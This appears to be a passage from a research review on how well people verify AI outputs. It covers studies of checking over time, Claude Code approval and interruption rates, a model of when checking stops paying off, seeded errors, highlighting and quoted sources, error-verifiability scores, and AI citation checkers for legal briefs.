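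| When the silent defect appeared | Silent defects caught |
|---|---|
| Before the round's visible failure | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Straight after the visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After the visible failure and one correct function | 1 of 11 (9%) |

Dissanayake and colleagues compare the last two rows and find a statistically significant drop (p = 0.046), which could suggest that one success is enough to undo the warning. The first row makes that explanation doubtful. If the warning had worn off, detection should have returned to about 39%, the rate without a warning, but it fell to 9%. The 11 attempts came from only six people, and detection ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect. The researchers adjusted for difficulty, but chance may still account for much of the gap. Overall, people caught about as many silent defects after a visible failure as before one.

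### Over weeks

Alimardani suspected that law students checked outputs less over time, a pattern called verification drift. Alibaba's customer service agents sent more suggestions unedited over four weeks. However, neither study recorded how much people checked.

*Less Deliberate in Teams* (Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the same 96 students after each of six assignments in a US data analytics course, which ran from late September to early December. Among students who had used a language model, 59.5% said they ran tests on its code for individual assignments, compared with 20.5% for team assignments. The share who did no checking rose from 3.7% to 8.1%.

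Time is an unlikely cause of the drop, because individual and team assignments alternated, and the last individual assignment was due after two of the three team ones. The type of work explains part of the drop. The first team assignment asked students only to choose a topic, write research questions and find data, which left little code to test. The later team assignments involved coding, and testing recovered somewhat, though not to the level of individual work.

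Nizamani and colleagues suggest that each student assumed a teammate would catch the errors. But a team that divided the work efficiently could give the same survey result. If one member of a four-person team runs all the tests, only 25% of the members will report running any, even though the team has tested all the code. Employees who approve the same output can also rely on each other to catch errors, and an employer could reduce this problem by naming the person who does each check.

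### Over months

A six-month survey at a German university campus recorded a large increase in AI use but did not measure checking directly. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 students and staff in the first wave, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. The share using AI daily rose from 52.4% (11 people) in the first wave to 95.7% (22 people) in the third. Participants also tried four mathematical problems, and those who used ChatGPT said whether they thought its answer was correct and whether they could prove it.

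Hümmer and colleagues report that people's confidence in their ability to verify an answer declined on the harder problems. People could lose this confidence and still check as much as before. The participants also changed between waves, and the researchers ran no significance tests, so with groups this small the trend may not be real.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least 10 agent-written pull requests on GitHub between January and July 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.5% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the later half, with 52% of reviewers approving more often and 28% less often. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, the rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the last tenth.

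Reviewers' comments averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last, and they referred to specific parts of the code about as often. If reviewers had stopped paying attention, their comments might have become shorter or vaguer. However, a reviewer who approves a change without reading it has no reason to comment, so these results show only that the comments people did write were still useful.

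Approval of human-written changes showed no trend over the same months, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general. But the agents may have produced better code, or people may have learnt which jobs to give them. Yu and colleagues found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. This suggests that steady improvement in the agents was not the whole explanation, but they can't rule out that it was. The number of bugs found after merging would be better evidence, but their data don't include it.

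Other long-term evidence is also mixed. The best customer service agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study followed more suggestions over time, while programmers reviewed a growing share of the agent-written code they merged. The programmers could be reviewing more changes but objecting to fewer.

Checking may also rise and fall in cycles. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate student workers in the US between May and September 2025. They describe a cycle in which a failure draws a user's attention to a risk, the user adopts a precaution such as a checking routine, and the user then finds a reason to accept the remaining risk until another failure occurs. Interviews can't measure how much anyone checked, but if this pattern holds, a study might find more checking just after a failure than before one.

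Over longer periods, people may lose the ability to check even if they keep trying. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) argues that automated checking removes the practice that taught people to verify. It cites a 2014 study in which airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation had kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flying requires. An accountant who no longer prepares cost comments might similarly remember how to recalculate a variance but become slower to suspect a missing accrual. Earlier work has not established how long such skills last without practice or how long people need to rebuild them.

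### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many approve without reading. The figure is weak evidence on its own, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. The test with planted commands is much more informative.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a simple command does. Someone might reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, while few people have a preference about a command that lists the files in a folder.

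The 97% is also an average across users, so it can't show change over time. For that, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. In some sessions, users turn on full auto-approval, which lets Claude act without asking. They can still interrupt a turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

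| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise Claude. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. At the time, Claude Code required approval for every action by default, so some of the increase in auto-approval may only reflect people changing a setting to their preference.

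The figures don't follow a fixed group of people. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five or more a day. Such heavy users may have been comfortable with auto-approval from the start.

Users may interrupt Claude more often without catching more errors. Someone who approves each action can stop Claude by refusing a prompt, but with auto-approval on, the same person has to interrupt, so the setting alone would increase interruptions somewhat. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified by reason, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases and interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In other cases, they had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

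Whether watching an agent and interrupting it is worse than approving each command depends on the error. A permission prompt lets the user stop a command that would delete a customer database, while an interruption may come after the data is gone. The delay matters much less if Claude is rewriting the wrong function, since the user can undo the change, and watching the work may reveal the misunderstanding sooner than reading one command at a time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they run, because reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch errors.

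A drop in intervention can also coincide with better work from the model. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when customers let it work for longer. In February, it interpreted experienced users' habits as a sign of active monitoring, and in August it interpreted the high approval rate as a sign that manual review had become a habit. Both interpretations favour fewer permission prompts. They could both be right if prompts are a poor check and experienced users have found a better one. But neither page reports how many planted errors users catch by interrupting, so the only evidence for a better method is that experienced users interrupt more.

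### When it makes sense to stop checking

A simple model shows how a careful worker can stop checking too soon without getting tired or lazy. Checking an output is worthwhile on average when:

error rate × detection rate × loss > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes, a missed error takes 300 minutes to fix, and the worker catches half of the errors. Checking then saves time if the error rate is above 5 ÷ (0.5 × 300), or 1 in 30.

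The worker doesn't know the error rate and has to estimate it from experience. A standard formula for someone who starts with no view, Laplace's rule of succession, is:

(errors found + 1) ÷ (outputs checked + 2)

After n checks that find nothing, the estimate is 1/(n + 2). It begins at 1/2, falls to 1/12 after 10 clean checks and reaches 1/30 after 28. The 29th clean check brings it down to 1/31, just below the threshold, so the worker stops checking.

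If 5% of the outputs are wrong, a worker who finds no errors in 29 checks should keep checking. But someone who catches only half of the errors has a 2.5% chance of finding one in each check, so 48% of such workers (0.975²⁹) would find none in 29 checks and stop. Their mistake is to count every output in which they found nothing as correct, though some contained errors they missed.

| Outputs that are wrong | Average time a check saves | Worth 5 minutes? | Workers who find no error in 29 checks |
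|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 minutes | No | 86% |
| 5% | 7.5 minutes | Yes | 48% |
| 10% | 15 minutes | Yes | 23% |
| 20% | 30 minutes | Yes | 5% |

The rule works well when a tool is very good or very bad. Most workers with the 1% tool rightly stop checking, and nearly all of those with the 20% tool find an error and keep checking for longer. The rule fails most often when the error rate is only a little above the threshold.

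A worker who knew they missed half of all errors would double the estimate to about 2/(n + 2) and stop after 59 clean checks instead of 29. At a 5% error rate, this would cut the share of workers who stop without finding an error from 48% to 22%. But few people know what share of errors they catch, because nobody tells them what they missed.

A worker who stops checking learns nothing more, including whether stopping was a mistake, until an error causes visible trouble. If the 30th output turns out to be wrong, the estimate rises from 1/31 to 2/32, or 1 in 16, and checking becomes worthwhile again. This matches the cycle that Viana and colleagues describe. Checking a random tenth of outputs would take an average of half a minute per output and still provide some evidence, but slowly. With a 5% error rate, the worker would find an error about once in every 400 outputs.

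The vigilance decrement gives a tired worker less reason to check as well as less ability to find errors. If the worker's detection rate falls from a half to a quarter, each five-minute check catches half as many errors on average, so the error rate needed to justify checking rises from 1 in 30 to 1 in 15.

The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described weighing similar things, though real workers don't do these sums. The interviewees checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or had seen the AI succeed repeatedly. The calculation leaves out that some errors do more harm than others. It also relies on a constant error rate, but a new version of a language model may have a different one, so 29 clean checks of the old version would reveal little about the new one.

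### Seeding errors to keep reviewers alert

Some banks worry about staff who review AI output that is almost always right. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University says "people just aren't great at boring vigilance tasks". The consultant Leigh Coney proposes that companies periodically put errors into AI outputs, track whether reviewers find them and share the results anonymously with the team.

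Seeding outputs with known errors could help in three ways. It makes errors less rare, which vigilance research suggests should make people better at noticing them. If 1 output in 200 has a real error and the company adds 9 seeded errors to every 200, the reviewer will see about 1 error in 20. Reviewers also find out which seeded errors they missed, feedback that ordinary checking doesn't give them. And reviewers who care about their own or their team's score have a reason to check even when a real error is unlikely.

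American Banker reports no test of the proposal. The closest evidence comes from the feedback in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. After the first round, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They caught 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. The researchers varied which set of tasks came first, so an easier second set doesn't explain the improvement.

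Practice, rather than feedback, might explain the improvement, because every participant received feedback and there was no group that did both rounds without it. The percentages also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Sixteen people caught only one of the two silent defects, and the totals imply that 12 of them caught the later one and 4 the earlier one. If feedback and practice made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 8% of the time. The second round immediately followed the first, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last until the next day, let alone for months.

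A company that seeds errors must remove any that a reviewer misses before a customer or manager acts on them. The seeded errors also need to resemble the tool's real ones, because easier ones would inflate the detection rate. In the Auckland programming course, for instance, students repaired seeded errors much more often than natural ones. The company should also count false alarms, since reviewers who know about the seeding could raise their detection rate by rejecting more.

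Individual scores would take a long time to become reliable, because a reviewer who catches half of all errors could easily find from 2 to 8 of 10 seeded ones. Pooling reviewers' results, as Coney suggests, gives a usable figure sooner and avoids ranking people by luck.

Coney also recommends asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they verify an output, then looking for people who combine high confidence with low accuracy. In the Python experiment, confidence was a poor guide to whether people had caught a silent defect. Those who missed one rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases, and those who caught one were only slightly more confident. Asking how thoroughly they had checked was more useful, with ratings averaging 4.14 out of 5 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught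 it (10.8 minutes against 5.8), although some of that extra time probably went on repairing the defect.

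## How the presentation of an answer affects checking

Employers can also choose whether a tool shows reviewers an answer alone or adds a warning, coloured highlights, an explanation, links to sources or a passage from the source. Some of these additions help reviewers catch errors, but others make wrong answers more convincing.

A good presentation helps reviewers catch more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones or spending an unreasonable amount of time checking. The detection rate is not a sufficient measure by itself, because reviewers can raise it by rejecting more answers overall.

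### Highlighting doubtful text

*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment by researchers at MIT and the consulting firm Accenture. The participants were 140 Accenture research professionals, according to Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*. Each had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles and could use as much of the supplied ChatGPT text as they liked.

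Orange highlights marked statements that might be untrue. A blue list under the text gave points from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. Purple marked text that matched the prompt, internal databases or public sources, and so was probably right. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three displays.

| | No highlights | Orange and blue | Orange, blue and purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions caught | 17% | 54% | 48% |
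| Errors missed | 31% more than the highlighted groups in the first task, 10% more in the second | – | – |
| Time compared with no highlights | – | No significant difference | 43% longer in the first task, 61% in the second |

Marking doubtful text and omissions therefore helped and added little measurable time. Adding purple made the work much slower without any sign of better checking.

It is unclear how much the highlights helped people catch errors, because "31% more" depends on how many errors the other groups missed. If the other groups missed an average of 4 errors in 20, people without highlights missed 5.2 and caught 74% of errors, compared with 80% for the other groups. If the other groups missed 12, people without highlights missed 15.7 and caught 21%, compared with 40%. The article also doesn't report how often people deleted true statements that the tool had marked orange.

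The result for omissions is clearer, but it covers only points that someone had asked for in the prompt, because the blue list came from comparing the text with the prompt. If nobody had asked about a company's pending lawsuit, the list would not show that the text left it out.

The three groups gave almost the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of the types of errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, MIT's Gosline interprets this as overconfidence. But highlighting particular errors may not teach people about errors in general, in which case the groups that saw highlights were right to report no extra awareness.

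### Errors that the highlights miss

The researchers used software and human work to produce the highlights in this experiment, simulating a tool that did not yet exist. A real tool would miss some errors, and reviewers might then assume that unmarked text has no errors. The researchers planted some errors without highlights to study this, but the article does not report a separate detection rate for them.

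In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for visual defects in video games with or without an AI that pointed out defects. People using the AI found 24.6% of the defects it missed, compared with 34.8% for people working alone. People who had both the AI and detailed information about defects found 35.7%, so knowing what to look for seems to have made up for the AI's omissions.

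A tool can miss many errors and still raise detection overall. Suppose reviewers catch 35% of errors unaided, 80% of highlighted errors, and 25% of errors the tool leaves unmarked. If *h* is the share of errors that the tool highlights, their detection rate is:

0.80h + 0.25(1 − h)

Detection exceeds 35% once the tool highlights about 18% of the errors, and reaches 52.5% when it highlights half. But the errors that the tool misses become harder to catch than before, which is a bad trade if they are the serious ones. A tool that compares figures with a database, for example, might highlight a trivial rounding error and leave a misleading conclusion unmarked.

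Results obtained with accurate highlights may not hold for tools that highlight less accurately. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to answer quiz questions using AI summaries of fictional company documents. The participants could also open the documents, and each summary contained up to two deliberately inserted errors.

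| Display | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| One colour for all doubtful sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for sentences that contradicted the documents and sentences the documents didn't support | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and a written explanation | 86.9% |

Highlighting clearly helped, but the study was too small to show whether the second colour also helped. Explanations brought no measurable gain, yet participants tended to rank displays with more information as more useful. An employer who chose a display based on staff preference could therefore pay for explanations that did not improve accuracy.

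Kamei and colleagues' detector produced close to ideal highlights, marking all 104 wrong sentences and only 19 of the 501 correct ones. However, GPT-5 both wrote and checked the summaries, and errors placed on purpose may be easier to detect than accidental ones. Quiz accuracy was lower when the researchers reversed the labels in a small follow-up.

Better highlights may not always help. *QE4PE* (2025) tested highlights with professional translators correcting machine translations. Highlights made by people brought only limited gains over automatic ones, and the effect depended on the subject, the language and how fast the translator worked.

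### Highlighting supported text

Highlights can also link an answer to the facts behind it. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models colour the key facts in a question and the matching parts of the answer. People checking answers took 47 seconds on average with the colours and 62 without. They recognised right answers more often, but they also believed more of the wrong ones, so the design fails as a checking aid despite the time saved.

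Colours that mark the facts used in an answer don't show whether the answer used them correctly, so a wrong percentage calculated from two correct sales figures could still look well supported. The colours may also make a reader think someone has already checked the answer.

### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. The participants treated contradictions as a warning sign and looked for sources to confirm details. The researchers then measured the effects of contradictions and sources in an experiment with 308 people.

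Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers had prepared its responses using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. They varied whether each answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it had links to sources.

Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources raised reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they lowered reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent.

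One question in the earlier sessions was whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. If an explanation lists three Games for Paris and two for Tokyo but concludes that Tokyo has hosted more, a reader can notice the contradiction without knowing any Olympic history. Employers can't rely on wrong answers to contradict themselves, but Kim and colleagues suggest that tools could highlight contradictions when they occur.

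People who saw an explanation, sources or both were more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. They also thought the answer was better justified. These ratings can't show whether a display helps people judge an answer or only reassures them.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to check factual claims using a search engine or a model's explanations. Workers were faster with the explanations and about as accurate overall, but relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Explanations that gave reasons both for and against a claim reduced this overreliance, but did not significantly outperform search. Showing an explanation with search results was no better than showing search results alone, so adding sources may not undo the effect of a persuasive explanation.

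A link also helps only if someone opens it and reads the relevant part. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people used a chatbot that was wrong half the time to answer six questions. They could search the web freely, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They still accepted many wrong answers. Whether people checked depended more on their existing attitudes than on the answer, with some checking every time and others never checking.

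ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about a user's documents, both attach citations to individual statements. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that the user still has to decide whether the cited text supports the statement, which can require a lot of reading.

### Showing the relevant passage

A tool can reduce that reading by showing the source passage beside the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared this with two alternatives. They asked 162 members of the US public to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The details included where each study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones, such as "Alberta, Canada" for a study in Scotland.

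One group of 54 could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and the last saw a model's explanation of the answer. Irons and colleagues report the times, accuracy and acceptance rates below, from which we can estimate how often each group caught a wrong answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
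| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The estimates use the fact that accuracy counts right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, while the acceptance rate counts right and wrong answers accepted. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the wrong answers. With 30% of answers wrong, this gives:

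detection rate = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance rate) ÷ 0.6

For the full article, that is 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715) ÷ 0.6, or 0.74.

The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but the number of wrong answers they accepted differed greatly. Of 30 wrong answers, people with explanations would accept about 18, compared with 8 for those with the full article and 6 for those with passages. The group with explanations offset these errors by accepting almost every right answer.

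Checking answers against passages instead of the full article saved people more than a quarter of the time. They still detected wrong answers at a high rate, but they also rejected more right ones. Irons and colleagues suggest that people tended to reject an answer when the passages didn't contain enough evidence to settle the question. That would be sensible, but someone would then have to recheck the rejected answers.

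Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. For simple facts such as a location, it was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations and slightly more accurate than those with passages, though the second difference could be chance. A passage can confirm that an animal faces one threat without showing that the article mentions two others.

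The study's design put the explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer it received. Its explanations sometimes raised objections anyway, but participants often read a one-sided defence of the answer and believed it was a check. A model asked to look for errors might mislead people less. Staff who know the documents and can open them alongside the passages may also do better than these participants.

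Cited passages help staff check an answer only if the tool finds the right ones. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that models reliably identified the relevant document but often failed to find the text in it that supported their answer. Two methods of tying citations to exact passages made models better at finding this text, but the passages then matched the claims less closely in meaning.

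### Evidence without a verdict

A checking tool can also state whether an answer is right. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effect of such verdicts in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. A second AI had checked each sentence by searching the web and produced quotations, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score.

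The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which the second AI had low confidence. Its verdicts were right on only 60.5% of these, so people had plenty of room to improve on them. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of its output or none.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
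| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Opposing arguments from the AI | No clear change | No clear change |

Quoted evidence was the only form of help that improved people's judgements when the AI was right without making them worse when it was wrong. The small rise from 61.5% to 64.0% could be chance. Evidence may have been harmless because the AI could find useful quotations even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them, so people could still draw a better one.

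The AI's verdict could be right about a true sentence or a false one, so each of these percentages combines errors caught with correct sentences accepted and isn't a detection rate. The people in these groups judged about 14 sentences an hour, which is slow for routine office work.

A verdict could still be worth showing if it were nearly always right. In this experiment about four in ten were wrong, because the sentences were chosen to be the hardest for the AI. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time. Accepting its confident verdicts and giving the rest to people raised accuracy to 91.3% when those people saw quoted evidence, and to 89.3% when they had no help. Both figures rely on the majority view of several people per sentence, which few employers could afford.

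The benefit also disappeared with practice. When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of people later, their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quoted evidence no longer made a clear difference on the hard sentences, while the version with reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score made people less accurate than they were without help. An employer who tests a display on new staff should test it again after they gain experience.

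### Warnings and company chatbots

The easiest measure to add is a general warning that AI can make mistakes. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research relevant to chatbots that organisations provide for customers, patients or employees. They found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied. In one trial, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice.

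A warning that appears beside every answer can't show which answers are wrong. It may prompt people to open a source, but it may also make them more suspicious of right and wrong answers alike. In Virk and Liu's survey of marketing staff, every analysis carried a prominent warning, but all the participants still missed serious flaws.

Blanchard and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions or estimated quantities from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlights on words the model was unsure of, and advice that left people to work out the final answer themselves. Each measure reduced overreliance in at least some versions, but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the model. Some people became more confident after making the wrong decision about whether to rely on it.

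Specific warnings look more promising. In a 2023 study covered by the review, descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. An HR department might write "This assistant sometimes applies full-time rules to part-time staff" instead of "AI can make mistakes". Part-time staff would then know they had a particular reason to check. However, the department would first have to test the assistant to learn where it fails.

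Most of this evidence comes from quizzes, searches and simulated advice, because field studies of company chatbots are rare. Tone can make people less likely to question a chatbot. In *The Decision to Verify*, people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm tone than a neutral one. A company's name on a chatbot could have the same effect, though Blanchard and colleagues say researchers have barely studied this.

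Companies can't rely on customers to find the correct information themselves. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

### Measuring error verifiability

Developers usually measure how often a model is right, which doesn't show whether people can tell when it is wrong. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a separate measure called error verifiability, which is how well the justification shown with an answer lets a reader judge whether the answer is correct.

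To calculate it, raters judge each answer with and without the justification. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether raters judged it correctly without the justification. They then work out how often raters judge each group correctly with the justification, and average the four results. These figures are hypothetical:

| Answer | Judgement without the justification | Correct judgements with it |
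|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 95% |
| Right | Rejected | 80% |
| Wrong | Rejected | 75% |
| Wrong | Accepted | 30% |

The score is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.30) ÷ 4, or 0.70. With the groups weighted equally, poor checking lowers the score even when the model is accurate. Someone who accepts every answer scores 0.5 however accurate the model is, because they misjudge every wrong one.

Zhu and colleagues tested seven models on mathematical and factual questions, using other language models as raters. The most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores, mainly because they justified their wrong answers more convincingly. Staff who use a more accurate model may therefore have fewer errors to catch but find each one harder to notice.

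Changing only the style of a justification did not reliably help. The researchers tried simpler language, a more formal style and numbered steps, which had clearly helped Virk and Liu's participants with only one flaw. They also reworded the answers that a model was least confident about to sound uncertain, but this achieved little because the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Blanchard and colleagues cite more encouraging research, in which matching a model's wording to its internal confidence helped people judge its accuracy.

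Scores improved when the justification contained new information about possible errors. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several other answers to the same question and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked those that were wrong or impossible to verify, which raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09. Both methods add an automatic check before a person reads the answer.

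It isn't clear that people would benefit as much as the AI raters did. In a test on 40 mathematics problems, 19 undergraduates judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. The test did not include the improved justifications. The students' agreement with the AI raters was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is moderate, although Zhu and colleagues call it high.

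### One leave question, shown three ways

At a hypothetical company, an employee with eight days of unused leave asks the HR chatbot how many they can carry over to next year. Clause 6.2 of the leave policy allows five days, which staff must take by 31 March. Clause 6.5 lets anyone returning from parental leave carry over all their unused days. This employee has not been on parental leave, so the right answer is five, but the chatbot answers eight.

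| Version | What the employee sees |
|---|---|
| Bare text | "You can carry over all eight days." |
| With an explanation | "You can carry over all eight days. The limit is ten, so that nobody loses leave they have earned." |
| With the quoted clause | "You can carry over all eight days. Clause 6.2: 'Staff may carry over up to five days of unused leave. They must take it by 31 March.'" |

The employee could look up the limit given in the explanation, but that takes as long as looking up the original answer. The explanation also gives the employee a plausible reason not to check. With the quoted clause, the employee can find the mistake in the few seconds it takes to read, and could confirm a correct answer of five just as quickly.

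| Error | Bare text | With an explanation | With the quoted clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number of days | Visible only to someone who knows the limit | Visible only to someone who knows the limit | Visible, because the clause allows five |
| Missing deadline | Visible only to someone who knows the deadline | Visible only to someone who knows the deadline | Visible |
| Faulty reasoning, such as "the limit is five, so you can carry over eight" | Hidden | Visible | Hidden, though the clause may show that the conclusion is wrong |
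| Clause from an old policy | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden, unless the quotation has a date |
| Invented clause | – | – | Hidden until the employee opens the policy |

The quotation can also mislead. Eight days would be correct for an employee returning from parental leave, but clause 6.2 alone would make that answer look wrong. The employee might reject it and lose three days of leave. People in Irons and colleagues' study similarly rejected more right answers when they saw only passages. To prevent this, the chatbot would have to quote clause 6.5 as well, or link to the whole leave policy and state that exceptions apply.

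## Errors that software can find before a person looks

Software can check some outputs before a person reads them. It can look up a citation in a database, recalculate a loan ratio or search a code change for bugs, then flag whatever seems wrong. How much this helps staff depends on how many errors the software misses and how many false alarms it raises.

### Citation checkers

Liu and colleagues built a test for software that looks for the five types of citation error they had identified in court filings. They altered citations in 500 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, left another 500 unchanged, and added 300 statements by language models about what a court had decided in a case. Of the 4,499 citations in the test, 1,107 contain an error.

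GPT-5, a 2025 model, worked as an agent that could search CourtListener and the web, open decisions and record what it had confirmed. It found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score was only 55.0%. F1 combines two other measures:

- Recall is the share of all errors that the software finds, so it is the software's detection rate.
- Precision is the share of the software's flags that point to real errors.
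- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Rearranging the formula gives the agent's precision:

precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 0.55 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.55) = 0.41

For every 100 errors, the agent raises about 207 flags, of which 84 are right and 123 are false alarms. In the test, 100 errors are spread over about 400 citations. A law clerk who checked only the flags would do roughly half the work of checking every citation, and would miss 16 errors.

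Most briefs contain far fewer errors than the researchers' test material. At the same rate of false alarms, an agent would raise about 40 flags on 100 sound citations. That estimate may be too high, because the researchers altered only one part of each citation, so an agent that flagged both an invented case and the claim resting on it would get one hit and one false alarm. Even so, a clerk who keeps finding nothing wrong with flagged citations may start to dismiss flags without reading them.

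The type of error affects the agent's recall and the work a flag creates. The table includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper 2025 model, for comparison.

| Error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Gemini 2.5 Flash | What the clerk still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% | Make sure the case isn't just missing from the free database |
| Mismatched case name | 100% | 100% | Work out which case the writer meant |
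| Wrong page reference | 52.8% | 18.9% | Look up the official page numbers |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | Decide whether the difference matters |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 60.3% | Read the decision and judge whether it supports the claim |

Access to records explains many of these results. Without search tools, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors. About a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved lacked usable text or page numbers. The test also included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and Gemini wrongly flagged two-thirds. A clerk with Westlaw can clear that kind of false alarm quickly.

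Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, had the best F1 score, 68.8%. It found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were right. For every 100 errors, GPT-5 found about 21 more than Claude Code and raised about 100 more false alarms, or five for each extra error found. A lawyer about to sign a brief might accept the extra false alarms, while a clerk with fifty briefs to read might prefer Claude Code. The F1 score alone isn't enough to choose between them, because it gives missed errors and false alarms the same fixed weights for every user.

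The excerpts were short, with a median of two citations, but GPT-5 still ran out of its 30 permitted steps in 29.5% of them. The longest brief in the collection has over 1,000 citations. But the agent did find more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made themselves, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. CourtListener doesn't record whether a decision is still good law, so a person has to check that.

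### Loan terms as formulas

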